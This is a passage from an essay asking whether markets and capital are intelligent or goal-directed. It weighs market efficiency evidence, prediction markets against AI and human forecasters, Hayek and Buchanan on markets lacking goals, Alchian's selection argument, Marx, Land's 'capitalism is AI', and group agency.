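Shiller's critics first attacked his statistics. Marjorie Flavin showed in 1983 that in short samples his method tends to find excess volatility even when there is none. In 1986, Allan Kleidon simulated share prices that were perfect forecasts by construction. They often failed Shiller's test too, because the simulated dividends wandered without returning to a steady trend. That same year, Terry Marsh and Robert Merton pointed out that managers deliberately keep dividends smooth, so dividends can stay steady even when a company's value changes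 a lot.

A deeper objection is that Shiller's main test assumed investors always demand the same return for holding shares. A share that pays $5 a year forever is worth $5 ÷ 0.05 = $100 to investors who want a 5 percent return. If they become less nervous and accept 4 percent, it is worth $5 ÷ 0.04 = $125. The price rises by a quarter without any news about dividends. Shiller replied that required returns would have to swing implausibly far to explain his results. But nobody can observe these returns directly, so any test of whether prices are efficient also tests an assumption about the return investors demand. In 2013 Shiller shared the Nobel prize in economics with Eugene Fama, the leading defender of efficient markets.

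Shiller's work is therefore weaker evidence against market intelligence than it first appears, but it does make it hard to claim that we know the overall level of share prices is right.

Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler's *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003) describes a simpler case, which doesn't depend on a theory of required returns. In March 2000, the electronics firm 3Com sold about 5 percent of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers, and announced that it would later give the rest to its own shareholders. They would get just over one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day of trading at about $95, so the Palm shares attached to one 3Com share were worth about $145. Yet a 3Com share cost only $82. These prices implied that the rest of 3Com was worth minus $63 a share, although it had a profitable business and about $10 a share in cash.

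Investors could normally profit from this by buying 3Com and short selling Palm, which means borrowing Palm shares, selling them, and buying them back later at a lower price. But very few Palm shares were available to borrow, and borrowing them was expensive. The gap took about two months to close.

The market publicly failed the test of epistemic efficiency in this case, because anyone could improve on its estimate with simple multiplication. Defenders of efficient markets can say that there was little easy money to be made, but that defends a different claim from Arbital's. Mispricings this obvious are rare, though, and investors usually have no such simple calculation to rely on.

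### Prediction markets, experts and AI

Prediction markets are easier to assess than share prices because their outcomes are soon known. On exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a particular event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 63 cents means roughly a 63 percent chance. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If you give an event an 80 percent chance and it happens, you score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.

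Markets with a lot of money in them do well against statistical models. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), every market-based forecast of the US presidential race was more accurate than every forecast based on opinion polls, and Kalshi also beat all the poll-based models in state and Senate races. Kalshi did worse on individual House districts, where its markets ran for only six days and attracted little trading. A trader who used the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight to bet against Kalshi's prices on control of the House would have earned 32 cents for every dollar staked. One polling error can affect many contests in the same election, so these results aren't hundreds of independent tests.

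The best human forecasters may be slightly better than the markets. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions from several prediction platforms and shows forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed its results on 57 resolved questions. The median forecast of 39 "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market (lower is better). The superforecasters had seen a market price, so they could build on the information in it. The sample is small, and some of the "prices" came from platforms where people don't trade for real money.

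Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, almost all of them AI, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for running so many tests. The comparison is slightly unfair because ForecastBench grades entries against a price ten days newer than the one they saw. But about three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard would have done at least as well by copying the older price. On a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 50, the institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

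AI forecasting improved quickly between 2025 and 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) still put people ahead of AI, but projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The company compares a team of professionals with a team of the best AI systems, using a score on which zero means equal accuracy. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of the company's research, reports that the AI team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, Metaculus found a score of −1.25 over 99 questions (95 percent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). The professionals were still slightly ahead, but the difference could easily be chance.

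The same tournament shows that adding forecasters doesn't always help. Combining the best 2 to 10 AI systems gave better results than the top system alone, but combining all 173 was clearly worse than combining the best 10. A market can avoid this problem if weak forecasters bet little or lose their money.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, built by Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all dated from 2024, so AI systems that kept improving were being compared with a fixed human score. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the institute lists the same limitation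 and plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI systems took the top two places. The winning system's developer estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours on it.

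Metaculus is a forecasting platform, not a market, because participants earn points for accurate probabilities and don't buy or sell anything. So the Cup shows that AI can beat human forecasters, not that it can beat a market price. The world's best forecasters don't necessarily enter, and the questions cover only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, had already described results from such tournaments as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

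*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) compares AI with market prices on 54 questions linked to Polymarket. With the most access to outside information, six of the eight AI models finished between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. Without any retrieved information, all of them finished below it. The leading AI systems therefore performed at about the market's level, although 54 questions are too few to detect a small difference.

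If AI could reliably beat market prices, it should be able to make money by trading. The evidence that it can is mixed. *Prediction Arena* (2026), which let AI models trade real money on Kalshi, had recorded only one profitable run by April, a gain of 10.9 percent over 23 days. According to the Hindustan Times article, the forecasting company FutureSearch has since gained 6 percent on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio, and a developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months.

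The developer may well be skilled, but his profit alone doesn't prove that he is or that the market was wrong, because luck is hard to rule out. At fair odds, no betting strategy gives more than about a 1 in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million. But millions of Americans use these exchanges, so a few could do it by chance if enough of them kept betting everything they had.

For now, the price in a busy prediction market is about as accurate as the best forecasts available, and far more accurate than most people's. If AI systems become clearly more accurate, their owners can bet against prices they think are wrong, which will move prices towards the AI forecasts. A market can therefore match the accuracy of its best traders, but only by drawing on their intelligence.

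### Whether an uneven system can be superintelligent

Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than current human groups, as AISafety.info also notes, so today's markets wouldn't qualify even if their prices were perfect. But this only settles how to use the term. A market could still be far better than any person at some tasks, and a future economy might meet the definition.

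Other sceptics object that organisations are too narrow to count as superintelligent. *Intelligence explosion in organizations* quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher on AI risk, who required a superhuman agent to be at least as good as people at nearly every skill they use to achieve their goals. An organisation may be better than people at digging oil wells, but it usually isn't also the best at writing novels or proving theorems. The post argues that we should judge an organisation only by the skills its goals require, and an oil company doesn't need to write novels.

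This reply is partly right, since people count as intelligent even though bats are better at catching moths in the dark. But the proposed rule is too broad, because a pocket calculator would satisfy it by having every skill it needs for arithmetic. We also can't apply the rule to a market without first deciding what the market's goals are.

A better and more modest reply is that a system can be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. Current AI is also uneven. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes AI as equal to or better than top human forecasters on standard questions, but probably still worse than superforecasters on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the risk of a stock market crash. An uneven record is therefore compatible with markets being superhuman at particular tasks, though it counts against calling them superintelligent in the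 general sense.

People who call markets superintelligent and sceptics agree about most of the results when markets are compared with their rivals one task at a time. Both accept that markets are very good at allocating goods and at forecasting events that people bet on. They disagree about tasks such as designing an airliner, which a company does and a market only makes possible. The first group credits the market for this work, while sceptics credit the company. The table uses the sceptics' approach and counts only what trading itself does. For chess, where there is no market to test, it uses the crowd that played Kasparov by voting on moves.

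| Task | Compared with one person | Compared with the best expert | Compared with an organised team | Compared with current AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocating goods across an economy | Market far ahead | Market far ahead | Market probably ahead, but nobody can measure by how much | No full-scale test |
| Forecasting a heavily traded event | Market usually ahead | About level | About level, with superforecasters perhaps slightly ahead | About level with the leading systems |
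| Designing an airliner | Market produces no design | Expert ahead | Team far ahead | No direct test |
| Finding out why a rocket failed | Market offers a clue but no explanation | Expert ahead | Team far ahead | No direct test |
| Choosing chess moves | Crowd ahead of most players | Crowd slightly behind | No direct test | AI far ahead |

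## The view that a market has no goals

A market could forecast every election correctly without having any goals. Hayek held that the market as a whole has no purpose of its own. The economist James Buchanan went further and denied that the market is even a means to an end.

### One plan or many

Hayek (1968), in *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought*, blamed the word "economy" for much of the confusion on this subject. People use it for a household or firm, which arranges its resources to serve its own ends, and also for the network of households and firms that makes up a national economy. In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), Hayek reserved the word for the first kind, where a single plan divides a given set of means among competing ends according to their importance. A family with $3,000 a month, for example, may put rent first, then food, then piano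 lessons, then a holiday. If the rent goes up by $200, the parents know to cut the holiday first.

The landlord and the piano teacher each rank what matters to them, but no combined ranking shows whether the teacher's new bicycle matters more than the landlord's roof. Hayek therefore called the national economy "a network of many interlaced economies". He named the order that arises from their exchanges a "catallaxy", or market order, after a Greek verb meaning "to exchange" and also "to change from enemy into friend".

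The second meaning suits Hayek's argument. If people have to agree on their aims before they can work together, those with different aims are likely to fight over the same resources. People who trade have to agree only on the terms, and they are more likely to gain if they want different things. A vegetarian farmer can sell onions to a wholesaler without knowing that they will be served with steak. Hayek accepted that in a large society we all sometimes help achieve ends we would disapprove of if we knew about them. He did not assume that traders are selfish, since somebody raising money for a hospital uses the same markets as somebody saving for a yacht.

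Hayek thought an organisation would be more effective than a market order if the organiser knows what resources are available and has one ranking of ends to serve.

### Order from shared rules

If nobody sets a common aim, something else must explain why so many separate plans fit together. Hayek (1981), in *Kinds of Order in Society*, gave the example of iron filings on a sheet of paper above a magnet. The filings have no aims, but each reacts to the magnet and to its neighbours in a regular way, and together they form a pattern. We can predict the pattern's general shape but not where a particular filing will end up, because that depends on details such as its weight and smoothness.

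In a market, the rules that matter most are the laws of property, contract and tort, which covers liability for harming others. Hayek argued that order depends on whether people keep to such rules, and that their purposes, which "may in many instances be wholly absurd", don't really matter. A man who spends his savings on garden gnomes has to buy them from willing sellers, so he brings income to a potter and a clay pit. If he stole medicine for a sick friend, his purpose would be more sensible, but he would be weakening the rules that traders rely on.

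Not all rules lead to order. Hayek pointed out that if everybody tried to kill anyone they met, or ran away from them on sight, their behaviour would be perfectly regular but nobody could cooperate. He also thought that preferring higher incomes to lower ones isn't enough to produce order, because people can raise their incomes in harmful ways.

This explains how a market can work without a goal, but it doesn't prove that markets have none. Hayek's most direct argument is that a spontaneous order has no purpose because nobody made it deliberately. That rules out the kind of purpose a hammer has, but not the kind of goal a mouse has when it looks for another way to the food. Nobody designed the mouse either, and Hayek counted living organisms as a kind of spontaneous order. Traders also share no ranking of ends, but that doesn't settle the question, because a mouse's nerve cells presumably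 don't share one either and the mouse still prefers cheese to soap.

The most common reason for thinking a market has a goal is that its orderly results seem to need one. Hayek's account removes that reason, so anyone who still thinks the market has a goal needs separate evidence, such as a proof that its behaviour fits a single ranking of outcomes.

### Buchanan's denial that there is a target

In 1945 Hayek compared the market's result to the solution that a single mind with all the information might have reached. Buchanan objected to comparisons of this kind in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), a response to Norman Barry, who had written that spontaneous orders appear to come from "some omniscient designing mind". Buchanan thought that defenders of markets who talk this way may have conceded the argument to their opponents.

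The comparison assumes that people arrive at the market with complete utility functions that already settle their choices. A designer who knew all these functions, and the limits on what people can have, could calculate the final allocation and impose it. The market's only advantage would then be that nobody has to collect the information.

Buchanan denied that people have such functions before they trade. They face real choices, and afterwards an economist can describe those choices as if they had been maximising something. But the choices produce the function, so the allocation that the designer is supposed to copy doesn't exist until people have traded. For Buchanan, order in a market is "defined as the outcome of the process that generates it".

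If Buchanan is right, the efficiency of many real markets can't be measured. Gode and Sunder could measure it in their auctions because they had given each random trader a value or a cost in advance. But a woman who goes to a flea market for a chair may notice an old radio, start haggling, and only then discover that she would pay $40 for it. If that valuation didn't exist in the morning, nobody could have included it in the largest possible gain, so there would be no maximum to compare the market's actual gain with.

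The weakest step is Buchanan's claim that even an omniscient designer couldn't know what people will choose, unless they lack free will. His reason is that people don't know their own choices in advance, but others can sometimes predict them. The woman's husband may have been fairly sure she would come home with a radio. Many philosophers also think a choice can be both free and predictable. And some values are largely settled before trading starts. A can maker can work out roughly what tin is worth to him from the price of his cans. Buchanan's point is more convincing for new products and chance discoveries, where nobody can collect the information because people haven't formed their preferences yet.

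Even then, his argument rules out only a target fixed in advance. A novelist can have the goal of writing a good book without knowing how it will end.

*The Market as a Creative Process* (Buchanan and Vanberg 1991) makes a broader claim, that a market economy as a whole "neither maximizes nor minimizes anything". Buchanan's former colleague DBx quotes the passage with approval on the blog Cafe Hayek. In Buchanan and Vanberg's view, a market economy lets people pursue what they value, under rules that allow them to try new ways of doing things and give them a reason to. They conclude that there is no independently defined objective by which to judge the results. They also connect an unorthodox tradition in economics with work by Ilya Prigogine and other scientists on physical systems far from equilibrium.

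A marble in a bowl has a goal in a very weak sense, because it comes to rest at the lowest point and so minimises its height. If Buchanan and Vanberg are right, a market doesn't have a goal even in this sense. Economists' theorems about what a market maximises typically hold preferences and technology fixed, whereas Buchanan and Vanberg emphasise that people keep creating new possibilities.

### Whether the market solves a problem

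Hayek and Buchanan both rejected the idea that society has a single objective to maximise. Sugden (2024), in *Hayek, Buchanan and the justification of the market*, finds an important difference between them. Hayek presented the price system as the solution to every society's problem of using scattered knowledge. Sugden calls this theory "reverse engineering". Nobody designed the price system, but Hayek explained it as an engineer might explain an unfamiliar machine, by working out what it accomplishes.

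Buchanan had rejected this approach in 1964, when he wrote that the market "is not a means toward the accomplishment of anything". He also objected to calling it a "computational device". In his example, Robinson Crusoe faces an allocation problem while alone on his island, because he has to decide how to use his time and materials. When Friday arrives, the two men have different interests but can both gain by cooperating. For Buchanan, a market consists of voluntary exchanges like theirs, and "this is all that there is to it". Sugden considers Buchanan's and Hayek's accounts complementary and attributes their difference partly to scale, because Hayek was explaining trade among huge numbers of strangers.

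Hayek sometimes used the language of purpose himself. In 1968 he wrote that competition "aims at" a state in which firms produce everything at the lowest possible cost. Elsewhere he accepted such language as shorthand but thought "function" was usually the better word. This makes his position consistent, because something can solve a problem without having goals, as a heart does when it supplies the brain with oxygen. In the tin example, the problem belongs to the people who need tin.

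Buchanan's position makes it harder to call markets highly capable. To say that a market allocates tin better than a central board would, we need a standard that applies to both. Hayek's standard was whether people could have produced the same goods at a lower cost. On his view, a market is like a pocket calculator, highly capable but not goal-directed. But if, as Buchanan held, there is no standard outside the trading itself, we can't call the market a superhuman allocator or a poor one.

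### Markets that somebody designed

Some markets do have a maker. For example, governments auction licences to use parts of the radio spectrum, and often choose the rules so that the licences go to the companies that can use them best. The government's purpose may then seem to become the market's.

Hayek thought a spontaneous order could conceivably rest entirely on rules that people had made on purpose. In his comparison, we can create the conditions in which a crystal forms, but we can't place each molecule. Similarly, officials can decide who may bid for licences and how, but they don't know what each licence is worth to each company, which is a good reason to hold an auction.

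Suppose the bidders secretly agree not to compete, and the licences go cheaply to the wrong companies. The auction only applies its rules to the bids it receives, so it doesn't try another way of getting the licences to the right companies. If the officials find out, they may change the rules before the next auction. The officials are goal-directed, and the larger system of officials and auctions may be too, but the auction alone isn't.

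Kidney exchanges are a harder case for this view. Ann needs a kidney and her brother is willing to donate one, but his isn't compatible. Bob and his wife have the same problem. If Ann's brother can donate to Bob, and Bob's wife can donate to Ann, both patients get a transplant. When there are many such pairs, a computer program can search for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and search again if a donor drops out. The program chooses swaps for their outcome, much as a chess program chooses moves.

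However, most countries ban payment for kidneys, so these exchanges have no prices and are markets only in a loose sense. The program also works from a list of known patients and donors and applies a single objective to all of them. In Hayek's terms, this is an organisation with a plan. The example shows that a central matching system can be goal-directed, but it isn't evidence that trading at prices can be.

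In January 2021, during the controversy over the soaring share price of the video game retailer GameStop, the economist David Henderson wrote on the website Econlib, "Markets don't have purposes; people do." He was replying to a reader, Jonathan Seder, who had written that capital markets exist to discover share prices and direct money to its most productive uses. Henderson said that he buys shares to make himself better off, and that the information in the resulting price is a useful side effect. Similarly, if new programmers earn $80,000 a year and new social workers $45,000, the difference can help students decide what to study, but helping them isn't its purpose.

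Another reader, Daniel Carroll, answered that markets get their purposes from the people who make their laws and rules, as a watch gets its purpose from others. A third, Jon Murphy, replied that the purpose then belongs to those people. Seder added that people had created places such as the New York Stock Exchange primarily to discover prices. He may be right about the exchange, but it is an organisation with managers, and the people who trade on it have their own purposes.

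Part of this dispute is about words. In ordinary English, a hammer has a purpose, and so does a spectrum auction. But a hammer that misses the nail doesn't try something else, so having a purpose in this sense doesn't make something goal-directed.

Henderson said that price signals have no purposes because they are "inanimate", but a chess program is also inanimate, and it still chooses moves because of the positions they lead to. The rigged auction provides better support for his conclusion, because it doesn't adjust when it fails to produce the result its designers wanted.

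### What "market failure" means without a goal

Economists say that a market has failed when, for example, factories pollute a river because they don't have to pay for the damage. The phrase suggests that the market was trying to do something else. In the discussion on Econlib, Carroll defined market failure as failure to achieve the intended design. His definition works for a spectrum auction but not for the many markets that nobody designed. Murphy suggested that a market fails when something frustrates people's purposes, which avoids giving the market a purpose of its own.

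Murphy's definition is too broad as it stands. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery has had his purposes frustrated, but few economists would call that a market failure. Sugden explains that trades constantly affect outsiders by changing prices, helping some and hurting others. If everyone had a veto over every trade, people would lose the incentive to find new ways to benefit their trading partners.

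By a narrower definition, a market fails when its outcome isn't Pareto-optimal, meaning that people have missed a deal that could have helped some of them without hurting anyone. Suppose a dye works saves $100 a day by dumping waste in a river, and this costs a laundry downstream $300 a day. If the laundry paid the dye works $200 a day to stop, both would be $100 a day better off. But if the waste harms a thousand small users of the river, they may never manage to organise such a deal. The bakery case normally involves no missed deal, because saving the old baker's business would cost his rival and the customers more than he would gain.

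This standard relies only on what the dye works and the laundry want. We can call the result a failure without thinking the market had a goal, just as a farmer can talk about a crop failure without thinking the field was trying to grow wheat.

Buchanan would still ask how an economist knows that the damage is worth $300 to the laundry. If people's valuations emerge only when they choose, the economist can propose a remedy but has to see whether the people affected accept it. This fits Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's political theory, which, as Sugden explains, uses unanimous agreement as its benchmark. Relying on agreement also makes market failures hard to identify when many people are involved. Among a thousand river users, a few may hold out for a better deal and block a remedy that would benefit everyone, so we could infer little from the lack of agreement about whether the market had failed.

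## The view that markets and capital pursue ends of their own

Hayek argued that a market order has no purpose because nobody made it deliberately. Other writers think people who compete and trade can create a system that pursues ends none of them chose. They have looked for such ends in competition between firms, in the growth of capital, and in organisations such as companies and states.

### How competition selects firms

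Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that most economic models make extreme assumptions about rationality, for example that firms maximise profits with full knowledge of their technology and prices. Alchian (1950) showed in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that economists could explain much without these assumptions.

He began by arguing that "maximise profits" isn't usable advice when the future is uncertain. Suppose a manager has two plans. One will earn between $1 million and $2 million, and the other is equally likely to lose $1 million or earn $5 million. The second has the higher average, but nobody can say beforehand which will earn more. So she can't pick the maximum profit, only the range of outcomes she prefers.

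Firms need to make a profit to survive, but not the maximum profit, and in Alchian's account it makes no difference whether the owner calculated carefully, copied a neighbour or got lucky. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might think they had planned well. If the petrol moves to another road, the travellers stranded on that one can set off again, so the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

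Firms can produce the same illusion. Suppose wages rise, and employers all tell a researcher that they haven't changed the size of their workforces. The firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up using less labour, as if managers had responded to the higher wage.

Wealth can shift in this way even if nobody goes bankrupt. Suppose two groups of owners start with equal amounts of capital. The first group's capital grows by 5 percent a year and the second group's by 2 percent. After t years, the first group's share of the total is

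1.05^t ÷ (1.05^t + 1.02^t).

After 50 years, the first group has about 11.5 times its original capital and the second has 2.7 times, so the first holds about 81 percent. Total capital grew by 3.5 percent in the first year and now grows by about 0.81 × 5 + 0.19 × 2 = 4.4 percent a year, a rate that keeps rising toward 5 percent. Neither group has changed its behaviour and nobody chose a growth rate for the whole, though someone who saw only the totals might think the economy was trying to grow faster.

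This is also the main objection to finding a goal here, because selection can make an effect common without anything aiming at it. Alchian himself compared firms to plants that grow on the sunny side of a building. They grow there because the leaves that happen to get more sun grow faster, not because the plants want to.

The travellers come closer to goal-directed behaviour, since traffic shifts to whichever road has petrol, but only if some travellers are already on that road. If none are, all traffic stops, and nothing in the process sends a car to look for fuel. Selection also depends on current profits, not future ones. A firm that loses money for ten years will normally disappear, even if its invention would have paid off in the eleventh. An investor who expects the invention to succeed may keep the firm going, but that foresight comes from the investor, not from selection.

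Alchian accepted that business people have purposes. He thought they often imitate successful rivals, and that an imperfect copy sometimes turns out better than the original. In his comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian's account leaves out how successful behaviour gets passed on. If a firm profits by accident, its rivals can't easily tell what to copy, and the firm may not know what to repeat.

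Even a firm's long survival is poor evidence that it has pursued profit well. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is level with the other again. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so after a thousand years.

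### Competition that sacrifices what people value

Selection can also produce results that all the competitors dislike. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander (2014) named this pattern after an ancient god of child sacrifice who appears in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. One of his examples is fish farms that share a lake.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are 100 farms and each earns $1,000 a month in clean water. A farm that doesn't filter its waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $5 a month. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If all the farms use filters, each earns $700. An owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses $5, so he is $295 better off, and this is true however many others have already done the same. If they all switch off their filters, each earns

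1,000 − (100 × 5) = 500 dollars.

Every owner has acted in his own interest, and each is $200 a month worse off. An owner who keeps his filter on out of conscience earns $300 less than his neighbours and will probably be the first to sell up. *Meditations On Moloch* describes the general pattern, in which one competitor gains an advantage by sacrificing a common value and the rest must sacrifice it too or lose out to someone less scrupulous. Alexander applies this pattern to arms races and cancer as well as capitalism.

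The fact that no owner wants a dirty lake doesn't show that the system wants one. If the cost of running a filter fell to $4 a month, every owner would save money by using one, and the lake would become clean again. A system that was pursuing dirty water would need some way of stopping this. Alexander didn't believe the demon was real, but he thought that picturing the system as an agent helps people notice how far it is from being one.

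*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, calls it too pessimistic and suggests assuming that people are 95 percent selfish instead of completely selfish. In the lake example, the difference matters only if filters are cheap. An owner without a filter costs the other 99 farms $495 a month. If he counts their losses at a twentieth of his own, going without a filter is as bad for him as losing about $30 a month, including the $5 he loses himself. He would therefore pay $25 a month for a filter but not $300. If filters are expensive, the owners need an enforceable agreement or a law.

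### Marx on money that becomes more money

The growth example doesn't explain why owners let their capital grow instead of spending it. Karl Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, explained this by comparing two ways of using money. In the first, a peasant sells corn for £3 and spends the money on clothes. Marx wrote this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. The exchange ends with something the peasant can use, and he has no reason to repeat it until he needs something else.

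A merchant, by contrast, buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. He starts and finishes with money, which would be pointless if the two sums were equal. Marx wrote this circuit as M–C–M′, where

M′ = M + ΔM = 100 + 10 = 110 pounds.

This circuit has no set end. The merchant's £110 is still a limited sum, and he has the same reason to increase it as he had to increase the £100. If he makes 10 percent each time and reinvests everything, he will have about £259 after ten rounds. *Capital Volume II* adds production to the circuit. A factory owner buys materials and hires workers, the workers make goods worth more than what went into them, and the owner sells the goods.

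Marx treated the growth of value as the driving force and the owner as its representative. He wrote that as long as an owner's only motive is to accumulate wealth, he is "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". Value, in Marx's account, takes on "an automatically active character" as it changes from money to goods and back, which other translators render as "automatic subject". A miser also wants endless wealth, but he seeks it by keeping his money out of circulation, whereas the capitalist keeps putting his money back into circulation.

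But an owner can always spend his money. Marx accepted that if the merchant spends his £110 on things he wants to consume, it stops being capital. The claim that capital seeks growth is therefore partly true by definition, because money counts as capital only while somebody is using it to make more money. Owners can still cash in. Andrew Carnegie sold his steel company in 1901 and gave away most of the proceeds, much of it for libraries.

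A defender of Marx can reply that the steelworks kept operating under new owners, and that competition transfers capital to people who reinvest. Suppose both groups in the growth example earn 5 percent a year, but the second spends part of its return, so its capital grows by only 2 percent a year. Its share of total capital then falls from half to 19 percent in 50 years.

This reply explains why people who reinvest come to own most of the capital, but it doesn't show that owners have no choice. The second group's capital has still nearly tripled, and its members have enjoyed their money in the meantime. If all owners decided to spend more, growth would slow, and nothing in Marx's circuit would make them go back to saving.

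Some Marxists also object to interpreting Marx as saying that economic laws work automatically. *Crisis and "law of motion" in economics* (2010) argues that freedom, consciousness and choice were essential to Marx's theory, and that later Marxists neglected them when they adopted the idea of inevitable social laws from French positivism.

### Capital as a control system

The Marxist writer Ian Wright (2025) takes Marx's language literally in his podcast *Dark Marxism*, arguing in *Marx on Capital as a Real God* that capital is a control system in the scientific sense.

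Wright starts with a large sum of money invested in various firms, bonds and properties. The goal is the highest average return, and the rates of profit on the investments act as sensory inputs. The owner or a hired expert compares these rates, then moves money from the investments that do badly to those that do well. New profit rates come in and the process repeats.

Suppose a fund has $50 million in shipping, where it earns 4 percent, and $50 million in software, where it earns 9 percent. Its average return is 6.5 percent. If the manager moves $20 million from shipping to software and the rates stay the same, the average rises to

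0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.5 percent.

In Wright's view, the loop responds only to returns, so it can keep running while people lose their jobs or a forest disappears. He describes the people involved as replaceable parts, because a large fortune can outlast any owner or manager.

This is a better candidate for goal-directed behaviour than Alchian's selection. The fund puts money into software because of the return it expects, and would put it somewhere else if that paid more. The manager can also look for investments that nobody has tried. But the goal belongs to a particular fund, and Wright himself describes the top of the economy as a collection of competing controllers. The fact that each controller has a goal doesn't mean the economy as a whole has one.

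Wright's argument also requires people to matter less than they do in practice. If the fund's owner decides to sell everything and pay for a hospital, the manager's job is to carry out the sale, and the fund stops operating for profit. The buyers may keep seeking high returns from the same assets, but they do so because they want those returns.

### Capital as an artificial intelligence

The philosopher Nick Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, describes capitalism as positive feedback, unlike the negative feedback of a thermostat. In his account, commerce and industry stimulate each other, each round of growth leads to more, and the process becomes steadily more independent of people. He writes that it "grows in order to grow" and calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master".

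In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, Matthew d'Ancona quotes Land's belief that "capitalism is AI" and a 1993 essay that describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future". D'Ancona takes this to mean that later events cause earlier ones. *Exocapitalism*, a book on software and speculative finance, similarly claims that capital owns and governs itself.

Positive feedback can occur without a goal. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, the sound is amplified repeatedly into a howl. The sound grows because it has already grown, much as Land says of capitalism, but it stops when someone moves the microphone away, and it doesn't start growing again by another route. To establish that capitalism has a goal, Land would have to show that it finds new ways to grow when people block the old ones, and that this isn't just the result of individual investors seeking their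 own profits. In his essay, he asserts that growth is the system's only purpose but doesn't offer such a test.

Another objection is that capitalism doesn't accelerate as Land expects. According to an essay in the art journal e-flux, capitalism has produced only slightly better consumer gadgets while politics has stagnated, and the source of innovation Land relied on is exhausted. Recent progress in AI makes this objection less convincing. But even very fast technical progress wouldn't show that capitalism aims at it.

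Carissimo and Korecki (2024), in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, turn this family of ideas into a formal model. Each unit of capital gives whoever controls it some observations and some possible actions, and an action may generate new units. An "agent of capital" can be a person, a company, a nation or a computer program. It tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the capital it gains now, r₁ is the capital it gains in the next period, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much it cares about the future. For example, an owner can sell some timber for $100 now or $120 next year. If γ is 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 120 = $108 to her, so she waits. If γ is 0.8, waiting is worth only $96 and she sells now.

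One of the model's propositions assumes that agents of capital pursue accumulation, so the model can't be evidence that they do. It also gives this goal to each agent separately, and a thousand owners who each maximise their own capital don't necessarily maximise their combined capital. Carissimo and Korecki acknowledge that "maximising capital" is ill-defined when new actions and observations keep appearing, though an agent can still pursue it.

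Carissimo and Korecki suggest that "something akin to a will of its own" arises in capital, because most people want to protect the environment and avoid wars, yet capital grows through both pollution and the arms trade. The fish farms show how capital can grow in ways most people don't want without any will beyond the owners' own. Carissimo and Korecki also note that some investments improve nature and that trade does better in peacetime.

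Their conclusion is more cautious than Land's. They think capital can be artificially intelligent to the extent that optimisation drives it, but that people also act on ethical values, which nobody can reduce to quantities. They compare prices with the output of a language model. They argue that people can find meaning in both, but that this doesn't show there is any intention behind either.

### Whether a firm or a state can be an agent

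The case for goals is stronger for organisations. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argue that companies, churches and states can be agents over and above the people in them. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) lists their three conditions for agency: an agent must have states that represent the world, as beliefs do, have states that motivate it, as desires do, and be able to process both and act on them. Pettit gives the example of a robot that must register its surroundings and adjust its actions as they change, so that it still reaches its goal.

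A company can meet these conditions through its procedures. Its accounts and reports represent its situation, its board adopts targets, and its managers act on both. But adding up the members' opinions isn't always enough. Suppose three directors will build a new plant only if the plant would be profitable and the company can borrow the money.

| | Would it be profitable? | Can we borrow the money? | Should we build it? |
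|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

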